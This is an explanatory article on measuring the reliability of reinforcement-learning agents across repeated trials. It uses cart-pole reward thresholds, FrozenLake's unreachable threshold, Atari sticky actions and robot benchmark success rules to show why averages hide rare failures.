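# How the reliability of reinforcement-learning agents is measured over repeated trials, and why rare failures remain

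## Agents, episodes and the meaning of reliability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high scores become more common. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples that already include the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, control robots and, in recent years, use a language model to operate software.

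A reinforcement-learning agent can do well on average and still occasionally fail completely. This section defines the terms needed to measure how often that happens and to explain why long training does not stop it.

### The agent and its task

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced a software collection of environments for researchers to compare their algorithms on. It describes the agent as taking an action at each step, after which the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is the score.

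One task in the collection goes back to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole is attached by an unpowered hinge to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, lists the four numbers the agent receives: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. Together they make up the state, which describes the situation at one moment in enough detail for the simulator to compute what follows from the next push.

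In richer tasks, the agent doesn't see the full state. A language-model agent handling a complaint can see the customer's messages so far, but not what the customer would settle for. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that researchers often assume, for simplicity, that the observation reveals the whole state. The assumption holds for the cart.

The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. A crude policy for the cart would be to push towards whichever side the pole leans. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network. For the cart, the network takes the four numbers as input and outputs either a choice between left and right or a probability for each. Training sets the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output for each input.

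An episode, or trial, is one run from a starting state to an end. For the cart, an episode ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track. Otherwise it ends at a time limit, which is 200 steps in the older version of the task and 500 in the newer. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the return, which is the total reward in an episode, equals the number of steps. In the older version, the return is 200 if the pole stays up until the time limit, and perhaps 10 if it topples almost at once.

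At the start of each episode, the simulator draws each of the four numbers uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole initially leans by slightly under 3 degrees at most, about a quarter of the lean that counts as failure. The rule for drawing these numbers is called the starting-state distribution. It is narrow in this task, so every episode begins with the pole nearly upright and nearly still. A test therefore shows how the agent handles a pole that is 8 degrees over and falling only if the agent gets into that position itself.

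Because starts differ, and because many environments and policies have a random element of their own, the return of a policy is a random variable, in the terms of the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The usual aim of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over all possible starts and other chance events, weighted by probability. Observing J(π) directly would take infinitely many episodes, so a tester runs a finite number and takes the mean. Because J(π) is only an average, two policies with the same expected return count as equally good, however differently their bad episodes are spread.

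### Training and testing

During training, the policy keeps changing. The agent plays some episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters based on the rewards, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, because otherwise it would never discover that another is better. So when the pole falls halfway through training, the policy may be poor, or the agent may have been exploring.

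To test an agent, the tester freezes its parameters and usually switches off exploration, leaving a fixed policy. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues assess algorithms separately during and after training. During training, they track the returns of recent training episodes, including exploration. After training, they take the last saved copy of the network from each training run and test it without further updates. Brockman and colleagues similarly use "final performance" for the average reward per episode once learning is complete, and treat the time needed to reach it as a separate quantity.

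The probability that an agent fails its next episode is well defined only if its policy is fixed. During training, the policy may change between episodes, so the record of past successes comes partly from policies the agent no longer uses.

### Three kinds of repetition

"It worked in a hundred runs" can describe three quite different experiments.

The tester may have run the same policy from the same start each time, which shows whether chance during the episode affects the outcome. For the cart it does not, provided the policy always picks the same action in the same state, because the simulated physics has no random element. Every episode is then identical, so a hundred runs give no more information than one.

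In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one in customer service and one in general assistance such as web research, and ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the deliberate randomness in word choice, to zero. Small sources of variation remained, such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load, and outcomes still differed between runs. The temperature could not be adjusted for models that reason at length before answering, so part of their variation may be ordinary sampling.

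More often, the tester runs the same policy from new starting states drawn from the starting-state distribution. This shows how often a particular agent is likely to fail across the situations that arise in the task. The failure rate is the probability that one episode of a fixed policy fails under stated test conditions, and the success rate is one minus the failure rate. The share of episodes that fail in a test is an estimate of the failure rate, and the two can differ considerably.

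Reliability needs to be tested both from new starts and repeatedly from the same start, because neither test can replace the other. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of starts, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing from any start. Runs from new starts give the same success rate for both, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish such agents. Running each agent several times from the same start does distinguish them. An operator who knows the bad starts can then keep the first agent away from them, whereas for the second the sensible remedy is to try again.

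Finally, the tester may have retrained the agent from scratch with a new random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). Each training run produces a different agent, so repeating the training shows whether the method reliably produces good ones. Chan and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 30 times on a set of simulated robot tasks, and tested each resulting agent in 30 separate runs. This let them examine variation between agents separately from variation within one agent.

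Pooling episodes from different training runs hides whether failures are concentrated in a few agents or spread across all of them. In ten training runs, one method might produce nine agents that never fail and one that always does, while another might produce ten agents that each fail in a tenth of their episodes. The pooled failure rate is 10 percent in both cases. A short test is enough to find and discard the failing agent from the first method, but the second method produces no good agent to keep. Because a user deploys a single agent, they need to know that agent's failure rate.

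### What reliability means

Engineers defined reliability long before there were learning agents. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework, uses a definition from an international standard, under which an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. In the cart task, the item is the fixed policy, the requirement is to keep the pole up, the time is 200 steps, and the conditions are the simulator's physics and the range of starting states.

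Another international standard, which a draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards adopts, defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results. The word "intended" matters because an agent that drops the pole in every episode is consistent but not reliable. Here, reliability means how dependably an agent succeeds on every run, not how well it does on average.

Two agents balancing the pole on the cart can have the same average return even if one is steady and the other occasionally fails completely. Suppose agent A lets the cart drift slowly towards the edge of the track, so that half of its episodes last 190 steps and the other half last 191. Agent B balances the pole flawlessly for all 200 steps in nineteen episodes out of twenty, but drops it after 10 steps in the twentieth. Both have an average return of 190.5.

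Whether A or B is more reliable depends on what counts as failure. If the job is to hold the pole for at least 150 steps, A succeeds every time and B fails in 5 percent of episodes. If the job is to hold it for all 200, A has never succeeded and B succeeds in 95 percent of episodes. The average return does not show which agent is more reliable under either definition. This is why Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For a language-model agent, they also call for retesting the affected parts whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so old test results can become invalid even if the network is frozen.

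The problem comes partly from the choice of reward. The current version of Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes an alternative reward scheme that gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the pole falls or the cart runs out of track. Under that scheme, the average return is the negative of the failure rate. With a limit of 200 steps, it is −1 for agent A and −0.05 for agent B. An average can therefore measure reliability when the reward depends only on failure. Most rewards also depend on speed, distance, points or survival time, so a good average may come from many excellent episodes and a few disastrous ones.

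Real agents can also have good typical performance and still be relatively unreliable. Among the algorithms that Chan and colleagues tested on simulated robots, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but both ranked relatively poorly on every measure of reliability after learning. Those measures were the spread of returns and the average of the worst returns. A ranking by typical performance is therefore a poor guide to a ranking by steadiness. Steadiness alone is no reason to prefer a weaker algorithm, though, since an agent can perform consistently badly.

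Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that accuracy rose substantially across language models released over 24 months, while their overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on general assistance. They acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. An agent that succeeds on every possible run is reliable by definition, so capability and reliability can diverge only in agents that sometimes fail.

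Reliability differs from robustness, which a definition quoted by NIST describes as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. An agent that never drops its original pole but drops one twice as long lacks robustness. If the specification had included poles of both lengths, the same failure would count against reliability. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat robustness as one of four components of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. They tested it by injecting faults into the agents' tools and rewording the instructions. Most models handled the tool faults well, but many had trouble with the reworded instructions.

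A training method is reproducible if repeating the training gives the same result. A poorly reproducible method can still produce, on a lucky seed, an agent that rarely fails, and a highly reproducible one can produce agents that all have the same rare fault. Chan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for variation across training runs and across runs of one fixed policy.

Agent B's fault is easy to find because it fails in one episode in twenty, so a tester who runs a hundred episodes will almost certainly see it. An agent that drops the pole once in ten thousand episodes has rare failures, meaning that a test of ordinary size will often contain none. Its average return is almost the same as that of an agent with no fault. What can a tester infer from repeated trials about the chance that the next run fails? Why do rare failures remain after training that may have run to millions of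 steps? How many of them come from unseen states, such as a steep and fast-falling pole, that the agent never or hardly ever met in training?

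## Reward thresholds and when a task counts as solved

Researchers usually call a task solved when an agent's average return reaches a reward threshold that the task's designers chose in advance. They first used thresholds to measure how quickly an algorithm learns, although the word "solved" suggests that the agent no longer fails.

### From timing to passing

Brockman and colleagues wanted Gym's users to compare algorithms on learning speed as well as final performance, because anyone can improve final performance by using more computation. Their simple measure of speed was the number of episodes an agent needs before its average performance exceeds a threshold. They called the choice of threshold "ad-hoc". It might be 90 percent of the performance a very heavily trained agent can reach.

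An ad-hoc reward threshold is good enough for comparing how quickly agents learn, so long as every agent is held to the same one. Using a threshold to separate agents that fail from agents that don't would need a separate justification. Brockman and colleagues didn't offer one because they didn't claim that their thresholds made this distinction.

On OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page where users posted their results, "solving" a task means averaging at least its threshold reward over 100 consecutive trials. The threshold is 195 for CartPole-v0, the 200-step version of CartPole. It is 200 for LunarLander-v2, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 900 for CarRacing-v0. Pendulum has no threshold, so the page lists it as "unsolved" however well an agent does.

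A column headed "Episodes before solve" still serves the original purpose. Its entries for LunarLander-v2 range from 16 to 499,474 episodes. One entry for a walking robot is zero because its author wrote the policy as a formula instead of training it.

In Gymnasium, the reward threshold is an optional number that a designer can attach to an environment. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Register and Make* describes it once as the threshold for an agent "to have learnt the environment" and once as the threshold "for completing the environment". Neither description specifies how many episodes to average or whether the policy must stay unchanged during those episodes.

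This vagueness has misled readers. A contributor to Data Science Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, quoted Gym's older description, in which the threshold marks when "the task is considered solved". The contributor took this to mean that with a threshold of 200 an agent must balance the pole for 200 frames to succeed, which treats a threshold for the average return as a target for every episode. The Gym example code quoted in the same post averages only five episodes before it reports a pass. The Farama Foundation's page on the cart task once gave the thresholds as 200 for the older version of the task and 500 for the newer, but it now gives the registered values, 195 and 475. Because 200 and 500 are the highest possible returns, a single dropped pole would keep an agent's average below the threshold.

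### How many falls fit under an average of 195

OpenAI Gym counts the older cart-pole task, CartPole-v0, as solved if an agent averages at least 195 steps per episode over 100 episodes. That is 19,500 steps out of a possible 20,000, so an agent can lose up to 500 steps and still pass, however those losses are spread across episodes.

Suppose an agent balances the pole for all 200 steps in 97 episodes and drops it after 33, 33 and 34 steps in the other three. Its total is 19,400 + 100 = 19,500 steps, so it averages 195 and passes. An agent that drops the pole at step 195 in every episode also averages 195 and passes. If success means lasting all 200 steps, the first agent failed in 3 percent of its test episodes and the second failed in all of them.

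An average does put some limit on failures, and the limit is easy to derive. Let M be the highest possible return and T the threshold, and let q be the share of episodes with a return of f or less. Those episodes contribute at most f each and the others at most M each, so the average is at most qf + (1 − q)M. If the average is at least T, then

q ≤ (M − T) / (M − f)

For the older cart task this gives q ≤ 5 / (200 − f). In a passing test, at most 5 percent of the episodes can have ended by step 100, and at most 10 percent by step 150. A pass therefore rules out frequent early falls, but the limit rises to 100 percent at step 195, so every episode can end in a fall at that step or later.

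The newer version of CartPole requires the agent to balance for longer but tolerates more early falls. Its threshold is 25 steps below the maximum instead of 5, so an agent can lose 2,500 steps over 100 episodes and still pass. It could fall after only 10 steps in five of those episodes, compared with two in the older version.

Thresholds can also lie much further from the maximum. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent on Take Cover, a scenario in the shooting game Doom where the agent has to stay alive by dodging fireballs for up to 2,100 steps. The task counts as solved when average survival over 100 consecutive episodes exceeds 750 steps. An agent that dies at step 751 in every episode meets this threshold, and so does one that survives to the end in 36 episodes and dies almost at once in the other 64.

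### Car racing, where the scores vary

The leaderboard's entries for CarRacing-v0 show how much single runs vary even when their average meets the threshold. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes a car seen from above, on a track that the simulator generates anew for each episode. *World Models* also used this task. According to *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019), a track has N tiles, usually around 300, and the car earns 1000/N points for each tile it passes and loses 0.1 points per frame. The episode ends when the car has passed every tile, or after 1,000 frames.

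Under these rules, a score of 900 separates complete laps from incomplete ones. A car that passes every tile in 600 frames scores 1,000 − 60 = 940. A car that misses even one tile must continue until the time limit and loses 100 points, so it finishes below 900.

Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, trained their agent with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Their final agent averaged 903 ± 72 over 100 random tracks, which counts as solving the task. The 72 could be either a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how far single scores typically lie from the mean. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and, for 100 runs, is a tenth of the standard deviation.

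The 72 must be the standard deviation, because if it were the standard error, the standard deviation would be 720, which is impossible here. Scores on this task lie between −100 (no tiles visited before time runs out) and 1,000, and scores in that range with a mean of 903 cannot have a standard deviation above about 312.

Some of the laps were therefore incomplete. If all 100 scores had been 900 or more, with a mean of 903, their standard deviation would have been under 20. It is harder to tell how many laps fell short. If the scores were spread symmetrically around the mean, nearly half were below 900. But 75 laps at 945 and 25 at 778 would also give 903 ± 72, as would 99 laps at 910 and one at 190. An operator would want to know which of these agents they had, but could not tell from the published figures, which fit all three.

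After 1,000 generations, Risi and Stanley's best network scored 888 ± 66, just below the threshold. They continued for another 200 generations with smaller mutations and more trials per candidate, and reached 903 ± 72. The extra training raised the average above the threshold but did not reduce the spread.

Other passing agents were steadier. Ha and Schmidhuber reported 906 ± 21 for their full agent, which includes a network that predicts what comes next on the track, and a later leaderboard entry has 909 ± 10. Ha and Schmidhuber remark that a threshold of 900 leaves room for very few driving mistakes. This is true of serious mistakes, but an agent can still pass with twenty-five laps at 778, which means missing about an eighth of the track in a quarter of its runs.

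One entry, with a reported score of 901, should not have passed. Its developers used reward shaping, which adds artificial reward during training to make learning easier, to give the agent back some of the points it lost when it died. They then left the extra points in the test score. According to a footnote on OpenAI Gym's leaderboard, other users who tested the same agent got a score of 820 and found a similar error in another published program.

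### From a passing average to a reliable agent

People who take "solved" to mean that an agent works are relying on an argument something like this:

1. The agent's average score over 100 test episodes reached the threshold.
2. The score was the task's own reward, and the policy that earned it is the one that the user will run.
3. The average over 100 episodes is close to the policy's expected return.
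4. If a policy's expected return reaches the threshold, then nearly all its episodes do.
5. An episode whose return reaches the threshold is a success.
6. Therefore, the agent succeeds in nearly all its episodes.

Calling a task solved assumes that the score is the task's own reward, but the car-racing entry used a shaped score. It also assumes that the 100 episodes test a fixed policy, but they may come from the middle of training. In a tutorial for coax, a reinforcement-learning library, the program keeps a running average of training episodes and stops as soon as the average passes the threshold. The agent is still learning and exploring during those episodes, so the average may well understate the final policy's performance. Testing a frozen policy on the original reward fixes both problems.

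An agent can also pass by chance. Risi and Stanley's average of 903 is only 3 points above the threshold, and its standard error is about 7 points, so the agent's expected return could easily be below 900. Agent B from the previous section, which drops the pole after 10 steps in one episode out of twenty, has an expected return of 190.5. It would still pass about 12 percent of 100-episode tests, those with two falls or fewer, so a tester who repeats the test until the agent passes will probably get a pass soon. Running more episodes, with the number fixed beforehand, can make this error as small as desired.

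Whether a return at the threshold counts as a success depends on the task. In car racing, reaching the threshold corresponds almost exactly to success. In Take Cover it does not, since an agent that reaches the threshold by surviving for 751 steps has still died. A designer can fix this by choosing a better threshold.

None of these repairs makes the inference valid, because an expected return that meets the threshold does not imply that nearly all episodes succeed, however much testing is done. The agent that drops the pole early in three episodes out of a hundred has an expected return of 195 if that pattern reflects its true failure rate, and more testing would only confirm it. High returns in good episodes offset low returns in bad ones. A passing average can establish only the limit in the inequality above on how many bad episodes can be offset this way.

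### Applying the threshold to each episode

Comparing each episode's return with the threshold before averaging prevents high returns in some episodes from making up for low returns in others. The evaluator chooses a return c that counts as success and scores each episode 1 if its return is at least c and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is the observed success rate.

With c at 200 steps, the agent with three early falls has an observed success rate of 97 percent, and the agent that always falls at step 195 has a rate of zero. Lowering c to 195 raises the second agent's rate to 100 percent and leaves the first agent's at 97. The choice of c still matters, as it did for agents A and B, but it is now explicit, and the resulting percentage means the same thing in every task.

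A success rate does not measure how bad each failure was. In the cart task, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 199 reduce the success rate equally, but the earlier fall lowers the average return more. A tester who cares about both the frequency and the severity of failures should report more than one number.

The two calculations agree under some rewards. The alternative cart reward deducts one point for a fall and gives nothing otherwise, and the Farama Foundation lists its threshold as 0, the highest possible return. One fall in 100 episodes lowers the average to −0.01, which is below the threshold, so an agent passes only if it succeeds in every test episode.

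### When no policy can always succeed

Requiring success in every episode makes sense for the cart, where the physics has no random element. In other tasks, even the best possible policy fails often. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* describes a well-known example, in which the agent crosses a grid of sixteen squares from one corner to the opposite one. Four squares are holes, and stepping into one ends the episode. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other with equal probability. It earns 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps and 0 otherwise, so its average return is its success rate.

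Gym originally registered a threshold of 0.78 for this task. ZhiqingXiao (2021), in *FrozenLake*, a proposed correction to Gym's code, showed that no policy could reach it. The proof is a calculation that runs backwards from the time limit. Let v_t(s) be the best achievable probability of still reaching the goal from square s when t steps have gone by. After 100 steps it is zero everywhere. For earlier steps,

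v_t(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [r + v_{t+1}(s′)]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing on square s′ and r is the reward for landing there. Nothing follows a hole or the goal, so the later term is zero in those cases. Applying the formula a hundred times gives the value for the starting square at the start of the episode, which is about 0.74.

So an optimal policy fails in about 26 percent of episodes. On the larger map, which has 64 squares and a limit of 200 steps, the registered threshold was 0.99, but the best achievable success rate was about 0.91. Gym's maintainers accepted the correction. EnvPool, a library that includes the same tasks, lists the revised thresholds as 0.7 and 0.85 in its *Toy Text* documentation.

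OpenAI Gym's wiki page *FrozenLake v0* sets a different but equally impossible threshold for the slippery version, which counts as solved at an average reward of 0.9 over 100 episodes. For the version without slipping, the agent must reach the goal in all 100 trials. Requiring perfection is sensible there, since a safe route exists and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

Chance also affects whether an agent meets these thresholds. If the optimal success rate is 0.74, no policy can average 0.78, but an optimal policy would still reach it in about one 100-episode test in five. It would miss the revised threshold of 0.7 in about 15 percent of tests.

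libertininick's *Q-Learning Agent playing FrozenLake-v1*, shared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, has a self-reported mean reward of 0.75 ± 0.43. The ± is again a standard deviation. When every score is 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation must be √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.43, so it gives no information beyond the mean. The agent performs about as well as any agent can on this lake, but it still fails a quarter of the time.

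That agent can therefore make nearly the best possible decisions and still be unreliable. With a success rate of 0.70, it fails in 30 percent of episodes, and better decisions could prevent only about 4 of those 30 percentage points. The other 26 or so come from the slippery surface, so further training cannot remove them. Making the surface less slippery would, and Gymnasium has a setting for that.

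ZhiqingXiao could separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones because the lake has only sixteen squares and the simulator lists every transition probability. Nobody has such a list for a real road or a customer's behaviour, so testers usually compare an agent with the best one anyone has trained, as in Brockman and colleagues' 90 percent example. But if that best agent fails in 5 percent of episodes, a tester cannot tell from the failure rate alone whether a better policy would fail less.

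### What thresholds are good for

Thresholds remain useful for their original purpose. They take almost no effort to check, and they give everyone who uses the same version of a task the same target. Gym and Gymnasium change a task's version number whenever its behaviour changes, so old and new results can be told apart. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) recommend the cart and similar tasks for quick, simple evaluations of new algorithm implementations. A newly written program that cannot reach the threshold of 195 on the cart after thousands of episodes very probably has a bug, which its author can discover within minutes.

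For comparing learning speed, keeping the reward threshold fixed matters more than its exact value, and a few early failures make little difference to the result. Using the same threshold to end training is riskier. A program that stops as soon as the average reward reaches the threshold, as the coax tutorial does, may stop while the agent still drops the pole in three episodes out of a hundred. The agent then gets no more practice in the situations where it fails.

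## What is allowed to vary between trials

If the cart-pole agent's policy and the simulator are both deterministic (free of chance) and every trial begins in the same state, every trial has the same outcome. The observed success rate is then either 100 percent or zero, whether there is one trial or a hundred.

A tester therefore has to allow variation in the starting state, chance events in the environment, the policy's choice of actions, or the look and physics of the scene. The time limit and the definition of success usually stay the same throughout a test but differ between tests.

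How much repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose a tester draws m starting states at random and runs r episodes from each. If p(X) is the agent's probability of success from a random start X, the variance of the observed success rate is

Var(p(X)) / m + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] / (mr)

The first term comes from which starts the tester happened to draw, and the second from chance during the episodes. Running more episodes from each start shrinks only the second term. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, p(X) is always 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and repeating episodes from the same start adds no information.

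The two agents above each succeed 90 percent of the time, but one fails only from a fixed set of bad starts, while the other is equally likely to fail from any start. With 50 starts and two episodes from each, the standard deviation of the observed success rate is 4.2 percentage points for the first agent and 3 for the second. The first agent's second episode from each start repeats the result of the first, so its 100 episodes estimate the success rate only as precisely as 50 episodes from different starts would.

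### How programs memorised Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that neither the console nor the environment's original software had a source of randomness. Each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same score. A program could do well by finding a good sequence and replaying it without using the screen.

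To show how well an agent can score by repeating remembered actions, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has been through, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN, the neural-network method that first reached human-level play in a large share of the Atari games. The Brute also outscored DQN in Space Invaders but lost in the other three games tested. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it outscored the best learning method in 45 of 55 games.

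Researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by varying the start. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and k. These idle steps have no effect in Freeway. With human starts, the episode begins at one of k positions taken from a person's game. The game is deterministic after either kind of start, so a deterministic policy can produce at most k + 1 different episodes with no-op starts and k with human starts, however many trials are run. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well under both.

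Human starts, which begin each trial from a position reached by a human player, put the agent in very different situations but make scores hard to compare. An agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it starts late in the game.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, where at every time step the environment has probability ς of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The probability that a new action takes effect exactly k steps late is ςᵏ(1 − ς). With their setting of ς = 0.25, it takes effect immediately 75 percent of the time, one step late 19 percent of the time, and later still in the remaining 6 percent. An agent that replays a memorised sequence soon acts at the wrong moments, while one that responds to the screen can correct for the delay.

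A simpler remedy is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but this can ruin good play. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single random action can make it hop off the edge and lose a life. With sticky actions, the agent can send a neutral action before it lands near the edge, which makes another hop unlikely.

Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time with sticky actions. They included Sarsa(λ), an older learning method, which they used with hand-designed features of the screen. The table gives average scores first without sticky actions, then with them.

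| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost between 62 and 96 percent of its score in every game except Freeway, where its score was already near zero. DQN lost at most 11 percent and gained slightly in two games. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's performance fell substantially.

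Sticky actions seem to make some games harder even for agents that use the screen, although they were designed not to hinder algorithms that don't depend on determinism. Sarsa(λ)'s scores fell 10 to 19 percent in four of the five games. Given the spread over its 24 training runs, the drops in Asterix and Space Invaders are about four and seven times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be chance.

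The scores also come from the last 100 episodes of training, and the agents trained with sticky actions from the beginning. The table therefore shows that memorisation fails as a way of learning in a random environment, but not what happens when a tester adds randomness after training. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. Agents that had memorised the deterministic games did far worse when random actions replaced their own with a probability of only 0.005 per frame. Agents trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied.

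Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions with ς = 0.25 for both training and testing, and Gymnasium's current Atari games, labelled v5, use this setting by default. The older v4 versions leave sticky actions off, so two scores for the same game may have been measured under different conditions.

On the original emulator, a memorised sequence that once scored 6,909 would score 6,909 every time, so anyone who wanted only that score on that emulator could rely on it completely. The sequence becomes unreliable when the conditions include small disturbances, as they do in almost any task outside an emulator.

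### Fixed and fresh starting states

Simulated robot benchmarks usually vary the starting state, but often draw it from a fixed list. LIBERO, a widely used collection of manipulation tasks, supplies 50 fixed starting states per task. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), which tests robots on long household tasks, uses the same 50 scene seeds for every policy. *Mind2Act World* (2026) also fixes 50 instances for each combination of task, difficulty and scene. It runs end-to-end policies on all 50 but runs the systems it classes as agents on only five, so an agent's success rate on one combination can only be a multiple of 20 percent.

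A shared list of starts makes comparisons fairer, because no policy can benefit from easier ones. *WISE* (2026), which studies further training for robot policies, tests policies before and after that training on the same 96 simulated episodes. A difficult start then affects both results, so the difference between the success rates is less noisy than it would be with separate starts.

The disadvantage of a fixed list is that repeating the test never tries new starts. Suppose an agent fails from 1 percent of all possible starts. A random list of 50 starts has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, of containing none of the bad ones. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, running such a list ten times will never reveal the fault. Ten tests with 50 fresh starts each would miss it with a probability of less than 1 percent. Fresh starts are therefore better for finding out how a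 policy fails, although a fixed list is better for comparing two policies.

Nobody can reset a physical robot to exactly the same state twice, so tests on real robots always include some variation. These tests are also slow, so they have few trials. *RealDexUMI* (2026) runs 20 trials per task with a robot hand and deliberately varies the initial positions of the robot and the objects. *WISE* also runs 20 trials on its real robot, and it forbids retrying a failed run or helping the robot once it has started. With one retry after each failure, a robot that succeeds in 70 percent of attempts would appear to succeed in 91 percent of trials.

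The starting conditions used in training may be unsuitable for testing. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) trained a simulated robot to do housework, and it had particular trouble opening a kitchen drawer by its small handle. To speed up learning, they began 10 percent of the training episodes with the drawer already a fifth of the way open. They removed this help for the test. Otherwise, the success rate would have included episodes in which part of the work was already done.

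### Sampled and deterministic actions

If a policy gives a probability for each action, a tester can sample from those probabilities at each step or always take the most probable action, as common software does. Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement-learning library, has a test function that by default runs ten episodes with deterministic actions (*Evaluation Helper*), so one failure changes the observed success rate by 10 percentage points.

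Researchers often have the policy always take its most probable action, so all the variation between trials has to come from outside the policy. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) did this in *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They followed the official protocol of OGBench, a benchmark in which agents must reach specified goals, and tested each policy on five goals with 50 episodes per goal.

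Removing the randomness does not always improve performance. Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents tend to score higher when they occasionally take a random action than when they always take the one they rate best. This is plausibly because a deterministic agent can get stuck repeating a useless movement, and a random action may free it. But a random action could also send the character off the edge in Q*bert. Since randomness can help or hurt, the tester should use the setting the agent will have when people rely on it.

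### Changes to the scene

Some tests also vary the appearance and physics of the environment. The *Setup* page in the documentation for ManiSkill, a robot simulator, tells testers to rebuild the scene at every reset, which gives objects new shapes in tasks where shapes can vary.

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot hands, varies the conditions in a more controlled way. It runs 100 episodes per task, 20 under nominal conditions and 20 with each of four changes: camera, lighting, physical properties and spatial arrangement. The episodes are also split almost evenly among three room layouts. The best of six policies succeeded in 24.4 percent of episodes, averaged over 30 tasks.

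Nominal conditions make up only a fifth of that average, so a policy that always succeeded in them and always failed elsewhere would score 20 percent, the same as a policy that succeeded a fifth of the time in every condition. Separate success rates for the five conditions would distinguish these policies, although each rate would come from 20 episodes per task and have a wide confidence interval. Changing one factor at a time helps identify the cause of a failure, but it leaves combinations untested, such as poor lighting with a moved camera.

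### When a robot lifts a can and then drops it

Suppose a robot has 200 steps to pick up a can. It lifts the can at step 60, drops it at step 90 and never picks it up again. Whether this trial counts as a success depends on whether the robot must still be holding the can at the end.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains robots with rewards from a model that watches video of the task. It counts an episode as a success if the robot meets the goal at any moment, even by lifting an object briefly. *OpenRUA* (2026) also keeps a success once the robot has achieved it, whatever happens afterwards. ManiSkill records success at any moment and success at the final step separately, but describes the first as the figure researchers typically report for robots that learn from demonstrations.

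The robot failed by the rule in *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), which checks the goal at a preset end of the episode. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) also counts a "success" only if the goal is met at the end of the episode. It separately reports "transient success", which means the robot met the goal at any moment, and the fraction of steps on which the robot met the goal, which would be 15 percent for the can. In one of its tasks, the robot pushes a cube to a target, and the cube is much more likely to pass through the target by accident than to stop on it.

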